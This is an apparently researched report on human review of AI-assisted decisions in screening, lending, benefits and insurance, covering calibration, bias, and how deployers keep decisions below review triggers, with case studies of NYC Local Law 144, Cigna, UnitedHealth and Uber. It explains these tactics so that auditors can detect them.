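Only 7.2% of the examinations in the AI group scored 10 and went to two readers. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower than in the other group, but this could be chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did. The headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* includes "Fewer missed cancer cases", which the interval cancer figures don't establish. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the trial did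 not measure deaths or overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm).

This is strong evidence that a score can guide how the second reader's time is used. The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from routing, because the radiologists also saw the marks and scores. It also doesn't justify leaving cases unread, since a person looked at every examination.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, is an interim report on the first 80,000 women in a mammography screening trial. Radiologists found 208 cancers among the 2,875 examinations scored 10, and 36 among the 36,815 that had a single reader. Thirty of those 36 had scored 8 or 9, and the other six were among 30,464 examinations scored 1 to 7. A second reader for every 8 and 9 would have added about 14% to the readings, so a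 lower cut-off was feasible.

But these are only the cancers that the single reader noticed, and that reader knew the score was low. The researchers wanted radiologists to be less suspicious of low-risk images, to avoid false alarms, and more suspicious of high-risk ones. If the AI and the reader both miss a cancer, it appears only later, as an interval cancer. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had scored 10, but only 45% of interval cancers had. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports shares of 92.7% and 40.0%. The score is therefore much better at finding the cancers that radiologists also find, though some interval cancers were probably invisible to any reader at screening.

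### Mammograms that nobody reads

A Spanish trial, AITIC, went further than MASAI (abstract published by France's Institut national du cancer, 2026). According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the software labelled 19,917 of 31,301 examinations normal without human reading, and two radiologists read the other 11,384 with AI support. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, and they found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 examinations instead of 6.3. They also called back 14.8% more women, which failed the trial's test for an acceptable recall rate.

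Other studies have people read every image. In Britain's GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two people read each mammogram without seeing the AI's opinion. If the final decision was not to recall a woman but the AI disagreed, senior readers looked again. This doesn't reduce the reading workload, but the AI can't influence the first two readers, and a low score can't stop a person from seeing a case.

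A new trial of nearly 700,000 women is closer to MASAI. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, it will test whether most mammograms need only one specialist instead of two, and a specialist will still see every scan.

### Confident errors and ageing cut-offs

An AI's own score helps decide which cases a person should see only if it is well calibrated. In the earlier example of GPT-4o sorting parliamentary questions, outputs that scored at least 0.99 were right only 83.6% of the time. If each wrong label had cost $2,000, the expected loss on each of these outputs would have been $328. A $20 review of each would have been well worth the money, yet the routing rule sent none to a person.

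A cut-off can also go out of date while the model stays accurate. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography AI at two NHS services in 2023 without letting it affect care. They had set the cut-off using 2016 data. The AI flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The model still ranked the images as well as before, but its scores had shifted as a whole. After about two weeks the team changed the cut-off, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

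The team noticed the shift because the AI flagged far too many women. If the scores had shifted downwards, the AI would have flagged too few, and a manager could easily have mistaken the lighter workload for progress. Errors are also too rare to reveal such a shift quickly, because the two services found 73 cancers among 9,266 women and the weekly figures varied a lot.

A rise in errors among unflagged cases is hard to notice if reviewers check only flagged ones. Suppose reviewers see 1,000 of 10,000 benefit claims, and 27 of the other 9,000 (0.3%) are wrong. The agency then introduces a new form that the software often misreads, and the number of errors among the unflagged claims rises to 135 (1.5%). Reviewers still see about as many errors as before among the flagged claims. If the agency retrains the model and counts every unreviewed claim as correct, the model learns to treat the misread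 claims as safe, and their scores fall further. The agency would need to audit a random sample of unflagged claims to find the problem.

In cancer screening, many missed cases eventually come to light as illness. But a lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid, so some errors are never discovered.

### Who gets sent to review?

Models tend to be less certain about people who resemble few of the cases in their training data. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this makes loan applicants from groups with thin or incomplete credit records more likely to go to manual review, where they wait longer and depend more on the individual loan officer. Two applicants who are equally likely to repay may therefore go through different processes.

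A model can look well calibrated overall and still keep cases that need review from reaching a person. Suppose it gives 10,000 cases a 0.8% chance of being wrong, just under the 1% cut-off for review. For 8,000 of them, the true error rate is 0.5%, which makes 40 errors. The other 2,000 concern members of a minority, and their true error rate is 2%, which also makes 40 errors. The total is 80 errors, exactly 0.8%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. But all 2,000 minority cases should be reviewed under the cost rule, and none of them is. The deployer can find this only by checking calibration separately for each group.

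Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, and a deployer generally can't justify it. Sargeant and colleagues think an uncertainty cut-off is unlikely to count as direct discrimination, because uncertainty also depends on things like data quality and is not a close enough stand-in for race or sex.

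Indirect discrimination is more plausible. It occurs when a neutral rule puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Reducing errors would be a legitimate aim, but the lender would also have to show that sending uncertain cases to unaided staff reduces errors, and that less discriminatory options would not achieve the same aim. Sargeant and colleagues name three such options: recalibrating the model, setting separate cut-offs for different groups, and selective friction. Separate cut-offs might raise a question of direct discrimination, since the lender would be treating applicants differently by group.

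Human review can protect an applicant whom the software would otherwise have refused, and several of the laws described earlier give people a right to it. But it can disadvantage an applicant whom the software would have approved within seconds, and who instead waits days for an officer who may say no. Whether review is a disadvantage depends on how long it takes and how often it ends in refusal, so a deployer should record both for each group.

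Sargeant and colleagues consider friction legally safer than abstention because everyone goes through the same process and the reviewer still has the prediction. They don't claim that it leads to better decisions. Friction could also be unlawful if flags systematically led staff to refuse members of one group.

Public bodies must also consider equality before they adopt a tool and while they use it. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased, though nobody had to prove that it was. An NHS service that relied on the MASAI trial alone could not tell whether its tool was biased by ethnicity, because the trial didn't record it. Yet official statistics suggest that up to 35% of the women the trial targeted had an immigrant background. Kelly and colleagues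 checked their own system by ethnicity and deprivation and found no systematic disparities, but some groups had too few cancers for a firm conclusion.

Routing also affects who has rights under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. If a loan officer properly examines a flagged application, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the Act's right to human intervention doesn't apply. An applicant whom the software refused with high confidence does have that right. Under these rules, a person will see a confident error only if the applicant asks for a review.

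## How can a deployer keep a decision below the trigger?

A deployer can stay below a review trigger by changing how a decision looks in its records without changing the outcomes people get. It can add a reviewer who does nothing, rename the decision, make it earlier or somewhere else, split it into smaller decisions, replace refusals with delays, rate it as less serious, move a cut-off or make reviews hard to request. Some of these changes also make the decision safer, and a deployer that lowers the risk deserves lighter treatment.

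Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, while fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. A company therefore has a financial reason to shrink its duties while keeping to the letter of the law. They call this "avoision", a mix of avoidance and evasion, which they define as lawful conduct that works against the law's purpose and benefits the company. Because the Act was so new, they found few actual cases and reasoned largely from other industries.

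### Gaming or legitimate redesign?

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency allows agencies to change a project until it rates low. The paperwork can then look just like gaming, with a first rating of medium, some edits and a second rating of low. But a threshold is supposed to give agencies a reason to reduce risk, so an auditor can't treat every project that drops below it as suspect.

A better test is whether the effect on people changed or only the classification. An auditor can run past cases through the old and new arrangements, without human review in either, and compare the outcomes for each person.

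Suppose an agency's tool decides 1,000 requests for home care and wrongly refuses 40 people. The tool is rated medium risk, so staff must review its decisions. If the agency renames it an "eligibility assistant" and the rating drops to low, the agency has gamed the threshold, because the tool would still wrongly refuse the same 40 people. If the agency instead lets the tool only approve requests and sends the rest to caseworkers, the tool no longer refuses anyone, and the lower rating is fair.

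Many real changes will fall in between. The agency might restrict the tool to requests for under five hours of care a week, so that it wrongly refuses 12 people instead of 40. The other 28 now have a caseworker, but the 12 are still wrongly refused and have lost the review they used to get. Whether that's acceptable depends on how much five hours of care matters to them, so the dispute is about where the threshold should be.

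The test ignores motive because an overworked manager can let cases slip below a line without meaning to cheat, as happened at the veterans' hospital in Tuscaloosa, and the lack of intent doesn't help the people affected. A rerun can't show how people react, for instance whether they give up when an office asks for another form, so an auditor would have to follow up with some of them. Yew and colleagues concede that loopholes sometimes lead to useful innovation. When they do, the rerun or the follow-up should show that people are doing better.

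### Adding a reviewer who only clicks

An involvement threshold is the easiest trigger to avoid, because the deployer only has to add a person. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a person a gate if no decision can be issued without them, and a switch if the system decides by default and they can step in. Someone who must click "approve" on every refusal is a gate, even if they never read a file. On a literal reading of "solely automated", any gate would be enough to escape the rule. Baum and Laux think a well-prepared switch can protect people better than a gate who only clicks.

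Suppose a lender makes 50,000 automated loan decisions a year. A 15-minute review of each would take 12,500 hours of staff time, while a five-second click on each would take about 70. If either were enough to exempt the decisions from the law, the 15-minute reviews would take about 180 times as much staff time for the same legal benefit.

Clyde (2021) argued in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that companies could avoid the GDPR's protections by setting up human review departments. In his view, a firm with enough staff to review every decision faithfully wouldn't need the automation. This goes too far, since checking a good draft can be quicker than writing one, but it explains why a deployer that automates to save labour will be tempted to have reviewers just click to approve. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) see the same temptation in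 the EU's AI Liability Directive, a proposal since withdrawn that left out systems in which a human played a role. They quote the scholar Ben Green's warning that oversight policies "create a loophole" through which agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape blame for the harm.

The incentive to use a token reviewer depends on what the rules require above the threshold. Under the UK's rules, the lender could automate openly and offer a review on request. If 2% of applicants asked for one, the reviews would take 250 hours, so a token reviewer would save little time. A lender that falls under the EU ban and can't use an exception must either spend 12,500 hours on review or give up automation, so pretending to review would save it far more.

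The usual reply to token human review is that courts and regulators look at substance. The EU's joint guidance rules out "fabricating human involvement" to avoid Article 22, and *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), repeats that wording. In *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on recruitment by the UK's data protection regulator (ICO), a manager reads the applications that a tool has marked green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, although a person clicked to make each one. Its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), adds that spot checks aren't enough and that designing the automated decision-making (ADM) system doesn't count as involvement. Article 22 was behind an €825 million fine for Uber, according to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining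 automated decision-making*.

This is a good answer on the law, but it helps only in cases that reach a court or regulator. An applicant who reads "our team has reviewed your application" has little reason to complain, so the token reviewer also hides the evidence from the person most likely to raise the matter. The ICO's guidance isn't final either, and ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described it as forthcoming in mid-November.

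An auditor can check how long reviewers took, whether they opened the file and how often they disagreed. High agreement alone proves little, but staffing is stronger evidence. If the lender has one reviewer working 1,700 hours a year, that person can properly review at most 6,800 of the 50,000 decisions, at 15 minutes each. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such arrangements "fictional human oversight" and proposes testing whether reviewers are able to disagree. European deployers should also record the degree and stage of human involvement in their data protection impact assessment (a written analysis of a project's risks), which an auditor can compare with the logs.

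### Calling the decision something else

A deployer can also leave the process unchanged and say that the software only scores, summarises or triages. This gets around involvement thresholds and possible-severity triggers that exempt minor tasks. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) predicted that the AI Act's exemptions for narrow and preparatory tasks could become "an essential way" to avoid the duties on high-risk systems.

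The new label works because how much a human is involved depends on which step counts as the decision. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that picks the route but needs the driver to confirm every lane change. Similarly, a recruiter who signs every rejection letter approves the letters but not the ranking that determined who gets one.

The ICO warns in *What is ADM?* (2026) that an organisation that misidentifies the actual decision can easily be wrong about whether a person was involved. In one of its examples, hospital software sorts arriving patients by urgency with no meaningful human involvement. The ICO counts the triage itself as an automated decision, although the hospital hasn't refused anyone treatment. The SCHUFA ruling similarly treated a credit score as an automated decision where lenders draw strongly on it.

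A deployer can also label its system "not AI". Yew and colleagues describe "reverse AI-washing", in which a firm wraps an AI model in ordinary rule-based software because the AI Act doesn't cover simple rules written by people. A letting agency could have a model score every tenant overnight, store the scores in a table, and apply a fixed rule that rejects anyone below 40. The label wouldn't help much under the ICO's draft guidance, under which a shop's list of accepted payment cards is a human decision that software applies, but a judgement about a tenant's history and behaviour is a decision by the system.

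If a deployer has kept a decision below the trigger by renaming it, the records will show a label that predicts the outcome almost perfectly. If 97% of applicants marked "low priority" are rejected and nobody opened their files, the tool rejected them. Another sign is a new name that appears in the documents on a date when the software didn't change.

### Deciding earlier, or leaving it to a vendor

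Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a year and refuses 5,000. It then adds a pre-check to its website that tells people whether they are likely to get a loan. Most of those who see "unlikely" never apply. The lender now receives 5,500 applications, refuses 500 and lends to the same 5,000 people. Its refusal rate has dropped from 50% to 9%, and 4,500 people have no recorded refusal to contest.

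Screening out cases before the lender measures anything defeats nearly every kind of trigger. Clyde noticed the same thing in content moderation, where software flags suspicious posts and removes some of them without human review before a moderator sees any.

A pre-check can still be a good idea, because it saves people the time of a hopeless application and, in some countries, a mark on their credit record. An auditor has to find out whether the 4,500 people got anything in return for losing their right to a review, and whether the pre-check was right about them. That requires the number of people at each stage, including those who started and left, so a lender that keeps no record of the pre-check can't show that it was harmless.

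Involving a vendor makes it possible to blur who made a decision, which Yew and colleagues call "finger-pointing". Under the AI Act, a customer that changes a system's intended purpose can take over the provider's duties, so the provider has a reason to define that purpose narrowly. The customer has a reason to avoid any change that counts as substantial, perhaps by adjusting the instructions it gives a model instead of training it further. The ICO found that many vendors of recruitment tools didn't design or market them to make decisions, but that employers seemed to be using them that way. Yew and colleagues also imagine a firm that runs its AI outside the EU and has a person there turn the output into a decision about someone inside it. The firm could argue that only the person's decision reached the EU, though the Act's preamble states an aim of preventing such workarounds.

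The contract and the manual describe what the vendor thinks the tool is for. If the vendor wrote "not for use in rejecting candidates" in the manual, but the employer's logs record rejections within seconds of each score, the employer may be misusing the tool or the vendor may have misdescribed its purpose. An auditor should question both companies.

### Splitting one decision into several

Severity triggers usually apply to one decision at a time. For example, a rule might require a person to review any cut of four or more hours to a warehouse worker's weekly shifts. If the scheduling software takes three hours from a 30-hour worker every week, the worker has no shifts left after ten weeks, even though no cut triggered a review and nobody dismissed the worker.

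A deployer can also divide the work among tools. At a housing company, one tool might flag tenants who pay late, a second cancel their repayment plans, and a third choose which files go to the lawyers. Each tool's part looks minor, but together they decide who faces eviction. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, expects that companies' high-risk systems will be "fragmented, modularised, or rebranded" to avoid thresholds. He sees this as a rational response to rules that attach duties to categories, not a sign of unusually bad companies. Companies also have ordinary engineering reasons to build small separate tools, so using several doesn't prove that a deployer is avoiding review.

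Splitting decisions leaves a cluster of cases just below the threshold. An auditor of the warehouse might find 400 cuts of between three and four hours and only 20 of between four and five. That pattern could also appear if managers who had planned larger cuts settled for smaller ones, which is what the threshold was for. To tell the difference, the auditor has to add up each worker's cuts over several months. If workers are losing as many hours as before the rule, managers are splitting the same cuts into smaller ones. When a decision is split across several tools, the auditor has to follow one tenant through all of them, which is difficult if the tools don't share a case number.

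### Delays, document requests and smaller payments

As the relabelled awards at the benefits agency showed, a token payment is enough to keep a case below an actual-severity trigger. A request for documents can be an even cheaper way to do this. The software asks for a payslip, and if the claimant doesn't reply within 30 days, the case closes as "incomplete" or "withdrawn", as if the claimant had lost interest. Sending another automated request costs the agency almost nothing, but the claimant may need to take a morning off work to find the document.

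A trigger based on possible severity isn't affected, and broad legal definitions also make it harder to keep a decision below the trigger. The ICO's draft guidance says that setting the amount of a benefit is a significant decision, and that freezing a bank account can be one. When similar decisions affect some people seriously and others hardly at all, the ICO wants safeguards for everyone, unless the organisation is confident that it can tell the two groups apart.

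Asking for a missing document is often kinder than refusing a claim, and an honest agency will make many such requests. A fall in denials is suspicious when closed, withdrawn or very old cases rise by a similar amount. Requests for documents already on file are stronger evidence. The auditor can then check what the claimants had received six months later. If about as many as before ended up with nothing, the agency has replaced denials with another form of refusal.

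### Answers that lower the rating

Where a possible-severity trigger depends on a self-rating, the deployer can choose answers that keep the rating low. For example, a benefits agency might have to state how long a wrong decision would affect someone. Because it pays monthly, it answers "one month", although claimants whose payments it stopped by mistake waited five months on average to get them back. That answer is defensible if the question is about a single payment, but badly misleading if it is about the effect on the person.

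According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), the EU has not presented a specific method for calculating risk under the AI Act. Yew and colleagues call the Act's reliance on self-assessment a "self-grading loophole". They also describe "benchmark shopping", in which the developer of a general-purpose model picks tests that make the model look less capable so that it faces less strict regulation. A deployer can do something similar by choosing which period, group of people or kind of error to measure.

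Staff can also lower the rating of a single case, for example by recording the loss of a home as "temporary" because the tenant has a week in a hostel.

Earlier drafts of the questionnaire are the most useful evidence, if the agency kept them. If the system was legitimately redesigned, each changed answer should match a change in the software or the workflow. If the score fell from 53% to 49% over three drafts about the same system, somebody was probably trying to get below 50%. Scores that cluster just below a boundary across a whole government suggest the same thing. Auditors can also check the agency's answers against the complaints and appeals it received, which show how long the effects actually lasted.

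### Moving the routing cut-off

A deployer that uses the model's score to select cases for review can reduce the reviewers' work by raising the cut-off. Suppose an office reviews every case with an estimated error chance of at least 5%. Reviewers fall behind, and the manager raises the cut-off to 8%. The 400 cases this removes from review have an average error chance of 6.5%, so they contain about 26 errors that reviewers could have caught. The office can still truthfully say that a person reviews all high-risk cases.

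A deployer can also have good reasons to move a cut-off. The team testing Google's mammography AI moved theirs when the AI's scores shifted. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), which proposes a tool that sends possibly biased hiring decisions to people, recommends calibrating the threshold on a labelled sample for each deployment. A cut-off that never moves may therefore mean that nobody is checking it, so it isn't a sign of honesty.

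When staff adjust cases to get them under a fixed threshold, the cases pile up just below it, but when a manager moves the threshold, the spread of scores stays smooth. To detect a moved threshold, the auditor needs the date of each change and the reason for it. A change is probably calibration if it followed a test on recent labelled cases, and probably not if it came the week after the backlog peaked, without any test. If the share of cases sent to people rises and falls with the number of staff on duty, the office is routing by capacity and should say so. A deployer can also leave the threshold alone and rescale the scores, so the auditor should check changes to the model too.

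### Making review hard to request

Some laws require a review only if the affected person asks for one, and the deployer controls how hard it is to ask. It can mention the right on the last page of a letter, accept requests only by phone during office hours, or explain the decision so vaguely that people can't tell whether it's worth challenging. None of this requires changing the decision, so the checks on labels and ratings in the previous sections would not detect it.

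Under the ICO's draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), an organisation must explain how to get a review when it gives the decision. It must act on a request within a month, with up to two more months for complex cases or several requests from one person. The ICO adds that vague explanations can cause unnecessary requests, because people ask for a review just to find out what happened. That gives organisations some reason to be clear if requesting a review is easy, but if it's hard, a vague explanation probably saves them work.

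A low request rate may only mean that people accept the decision. It is more suspicious when reviewers overturn a large share of the few decisions that people contest, as with the Medicare Advantage denials. The deployer can review a random sample of uncontested decisions to find out whether other people had a case too. It can also use web and phone records to count how many people opened the request form or joined the queue and then gave up.

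### Which route works against which trigger

In the table, "defeats" means that a case can escape the trigger, and "weakens" means that it can do so only under some definitions of a decision or an outcome. Using a token reviewer counts as defeating only the triggers that it switches off. If a deployer rubber-stamps a review that another trigger required, the trigger still worked, even though the review failed. The lender's pre-check is an example of the only route that can defeat all five triggers.

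| Route | Involvement | Possible severity | Actual severity | Routing score | Request by the affected person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a nominal reviewer | Defeats | No effect | No effect | No effect | Defeats, if the right covers only solely automated decisions |
| Relabelling as a score, summary or triage | Defeats | Weakens | Weakens | No effect | Weakens |
| Moving the decisive step upstream or to a vendor | Defeats | Defeats | Defeats | Defeats | Defeats |
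| Splitting the decision | Weakens | Defeats, unless the rule adds decisions up | Defeats, unless the rule adds decisions up | Weakens | Weakens |
| Delay, document requests or a lower payment | No effect | No effect | Defeats | No effect | Defeats, if the right depends on a formal denial |
| Choosing inputs or answers that lower the rating | No effect | Defeats | Weakens | Weakens, if the model uses the same inputs | No effect |
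| Moving the routing cut-off | No effect | No effect | No effect | Defeats | No effect |
| Making review hard to request | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Defeats |

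## How often are such thresholds gamed in practice?

Nobody knows how often deployers game the triggers for reviewing AI-assisted decisions, because cases that stay below a trigger rarely leave a public record. The best-documented cases come from hiring, health insurance and ride-hailing. They include cursory human reviews and a law that lets employers decide whether it applies to them. Researchers can measure gaming in older fields such as public contracting, where contract amounts are on record, and they often find it.

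### New York City's hiring law

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool for hiring or promotion must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it and tell candidates about the tool beforehand. These duties apply only if the tool is involved enough in the decision, and employers judge that for themselves. The law therefore offers some evidence of how employers apply such a threshold, although it doesn't require a person to review applications.

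New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's rules limit that phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors. An employer that counts the tool's score for 40% and an interview for 60% therefore doesn't need to have the tool audited. Only the employer knows the real weights, and it doesn't have to publish its reasons for thinking the law doesn't apply.

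Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students check 391 employers for the documents the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. An employer without a published audit might be breaking the law, might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. The researchers couldn't tell which, a condition they call "null compliance". The 18 audits would mean nearly full compliance if 5% of the employers (about 20) used a covered tool, but less than a quarter if 20% (about 78) did.

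Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects one group, divided by the rate for the group it selects most often, and American regulators treat a figure below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination. Employers with worse results may have stopped using their tools, which was the law's purpose, or kept them and decided that the law didn't cover them. Employers also have some room to improve the figure. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law lets an audit leave out some historical data, such as particular periods, as long as the summary discloses this.

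In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. The comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases that it had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit found enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the department handled complaints. The comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, adds that the department had the most trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has agreed to adopt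 most of the comptroller's recommendations.

Better enforcement should reduce the number of employers that ignore the law, but it will do less about those that describe their tools as playing a minor role in decisions. To catch them, an inspector would have to see how the employer actually combined the tool's score with other factors.

### Cigna: 300,000 denials in 100 hours

When an American insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds, state rules generally call for a doctor to make that decision. At Cigna, one of the largest insurers, doctors did little more than sign the refusals. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reviewed internal records of a system, known as PXDX, that let doctors reject claims without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000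 in a single month. At that speed, the 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 50,000 hours at ten minutes per file.

This is the clearest numerical evidence of rubber-stamping in any of these fields, since it comes from the company's own records. But AI was probably not involved. Cigna has denied that PXDX uses AI, describing it as simple sorting software that compares the diagnosis code on a claim with the codes for which Cigna covers the treatment. The company told The Hospitalist that it uses the technology to verify coding. It has also argued that nobody goes without care because of the check, since it takes place after treatment, but the patient may still get the bill.

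Cigna's best argument is that a doctor learns nothing by opening the file when the codes are enough to decide the claim. That may well be true of many cheap, routine tests, but then software is making the decision, and the doctor's signature only makes it look like a medical judgement. A 2023 California class action accuses the company of failing to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require, and a House committee asked Cigna for documents the same year, ProPublica reported.

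### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth Group in federal court in Minnesota in 2023, alleging that it used an AI tool called nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care under Medicare Advantage. The tool estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing them with similar patients. It belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020.

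The surviving claims rest on a threshold that UnitedHealth wrote. Federal law blocked several of the plaintiffs' state-law claims, but the judge let them sue for breach of contract because the plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. UnitedHealth says the lawsuit rests on a "faulty premise" because the company doesn't use nH Predict to make coverage determinations. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the magistrate judge left that question for later.

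The March 2026 order requires UnitedHealth to hand over evidence that could answer this question, including documents on whether the company designed the tool to replace doctors' decisions, how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool, and how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended care. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code, data or rules. The staff records are probably more useful than the code for judging human involvement. If a care coordinator's bonus depended on staying close to the predicted number of days, a doctor's signature would be little evidence of independent judgment, however accurate the prediction was.

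The court refused UnitedHealth's request to limit the first stage of evidence gathering to the named plaintiffs. That limit would have left the court with too few files to show a pattern. In May it reset the deadlines for evidence and class certification. In August, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the two sides were arguing over a defence that UnitedHealth wanted to add more than a year after the deadline. Nobody had yet established in court whether the tool or the doctors made the decisions.

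### What Senate investigators found in 280,000 pages

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS (which owns Aetna), the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. It gives the share of requests for approval before treatment that UnitedHealthcare at first denied.

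| Type of request | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All care after hospital | 8.7% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing homes only | 1.4% | not given | not given | 12.6% |
| All requests of any kind | 7.3% | not given | not given | 7.6% |

Only the last row resembles what the public could see at the time. Denials of post-hospital care more than doubled, but the overall denial rate hardly changed because such care makes up a small share of all requests.

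The timing fits with automation driving the denials, since naviHealth took over this care for UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage patients in 2021. It fits less well with nH Predict as the cause, because UnitedHealth told the Minnesota court that it had used the tool since July 2019, well before the steepest rise. The table also counts requests for admission, while the named plaintiffs received notices ending their coverage. UnitedHealthcare told the investigators that nH Predict made no decisions about admission, and that a slide suggesting otherwise was wrong. Media reports cited by the subcommittee dispute this, and also describe performance goals that required reviewers to follow the algorithm closely.

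The documents are more specific about a second tool, which UnitedHealthcare's committee on care approvals considered in 2021. Much like a routing score, it approved some requests automatically and sent others to staff, based partly on how often the company denied that service and how much money an automatic approval would save. In testing, staff worked faster and denied more requests. According to the minutes, they denied more because they found evidence that earlier reviewers had missed. That may be right, but nobody outside the company has checked a sample. The committee was also worried about the cost of more manual reviews, though the subcommittee notes that the minutes don't show software taking denial decisions away from clinicians.

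In late 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to flag cases likely to lead to an appeal, with the stated aim of making the correct decision earlier. Such a tool would direct attention to patients likely to appeal rather than those with the most serious errors in their files. The subcommittee found emails about the idea but no evidence that the company built the tool.

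Where only a person may deny a claim, an insurer can gain far more by influencing that person than by avoiding review. In 2022, CVS estimated that automating up to 174,000 approvals would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs, or about $76 each. Its 225,000 denials of the same kind of claim had saved $2.5 billion in medical costs, or about $11,000 each. CVS therefore had little reason to keep cases away from reviewers, and it shelved a plan to require fewer approvals because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

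In 2019, CVS expected requests in the division that covers Medicare Advantage to grow by 16% while the team reviewing them shrank from 242 people to 220, an increase of 28% in requests per person. Automatic approvals could have absorbed the extra requests. CVS has consistently said that its software could not issue final denials, and that the company didn't direct reviewers to read the software's notes or base their evaluation on them.

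Even with 280,000 pages, the subcommittee could not say how much of the rise in denials came from predictive tools. It called the data "troubling regardless of whether the decisions" came from technology or human discretion. It found no evidence of how far Humana used automation to deny requests. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley have since asked all three insurers for more records, after new reports from the health department's inspector general, according to Blumenthal's office (*Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*).

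### Paying less instead of denying

An insurer can also approve a claim but pay less for it. In 2025 Aetna announced that it would approve many urgent hospital stays of at least one night without first checking whether the patient needed to be admitted. If a stay didn't meet Aetna's severity criteria, the insurer would pay the hospital a lower rate, similar to the rate for observing a patient without admission. Aetna later moved the policy's start date to January 2026. Cigna announced that it would similarly pay doctors for some complex office visits as if the visits had been one level simpler.

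Aetna said its policy would spare hospitals disputes over whether a stay was necessary. The American Hospital Association objected that the policy would let the insurer evade a federal rule on when Medicare Advantage plans must pay for an inpatient stay. Cigna said its policy targeted a small minority of doctors who bill for complex visits much more often than their colleagues.

Neither dispute depends on AI, because an insurer could apply either policy with a written checklist. But they are the closest real equivalent to the benefits agency that renamed its denials as tiny awards. Aetna's denial rate for these stays could fall almost to zero while hospitals earned less, and a rule requiring a clinician to review every denial would then rarely apply to them.

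Whether this is gaming depends on whom the rule is meant to protect. If it is meant to protect patients, it has done them little harm, because the patient has already received the care. But the hospital has lost money, and over time it may admit fewer patients with borderline symptoms, which no trigger based on individual claims would detect.

### Uber and Ola

Judges in Amsterdam have examined more closely than almost anyone else whether people took a real part in an automated decision. Four drivers lost their Uber accounts after software flagged them for fraud. Uber said two members of its risk team had to agree before it closed an account, and that its protocols required them to look beyond the software's signal. In 2021 the lower court accepted this as human intervention, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*.

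On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding for three of the four drivers. Uber had described its procedure but not what staff had done in these cases. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court had no examples or figures of drivers whom the risk team in Kraków had contacted after a first warning before deciding whether to close the account. It concluded that Uber had not shown the reviews to be much more than symbolic. The court found real human involvement plausible for the fourth driver because that driver had been interviewed before losing the account, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*.

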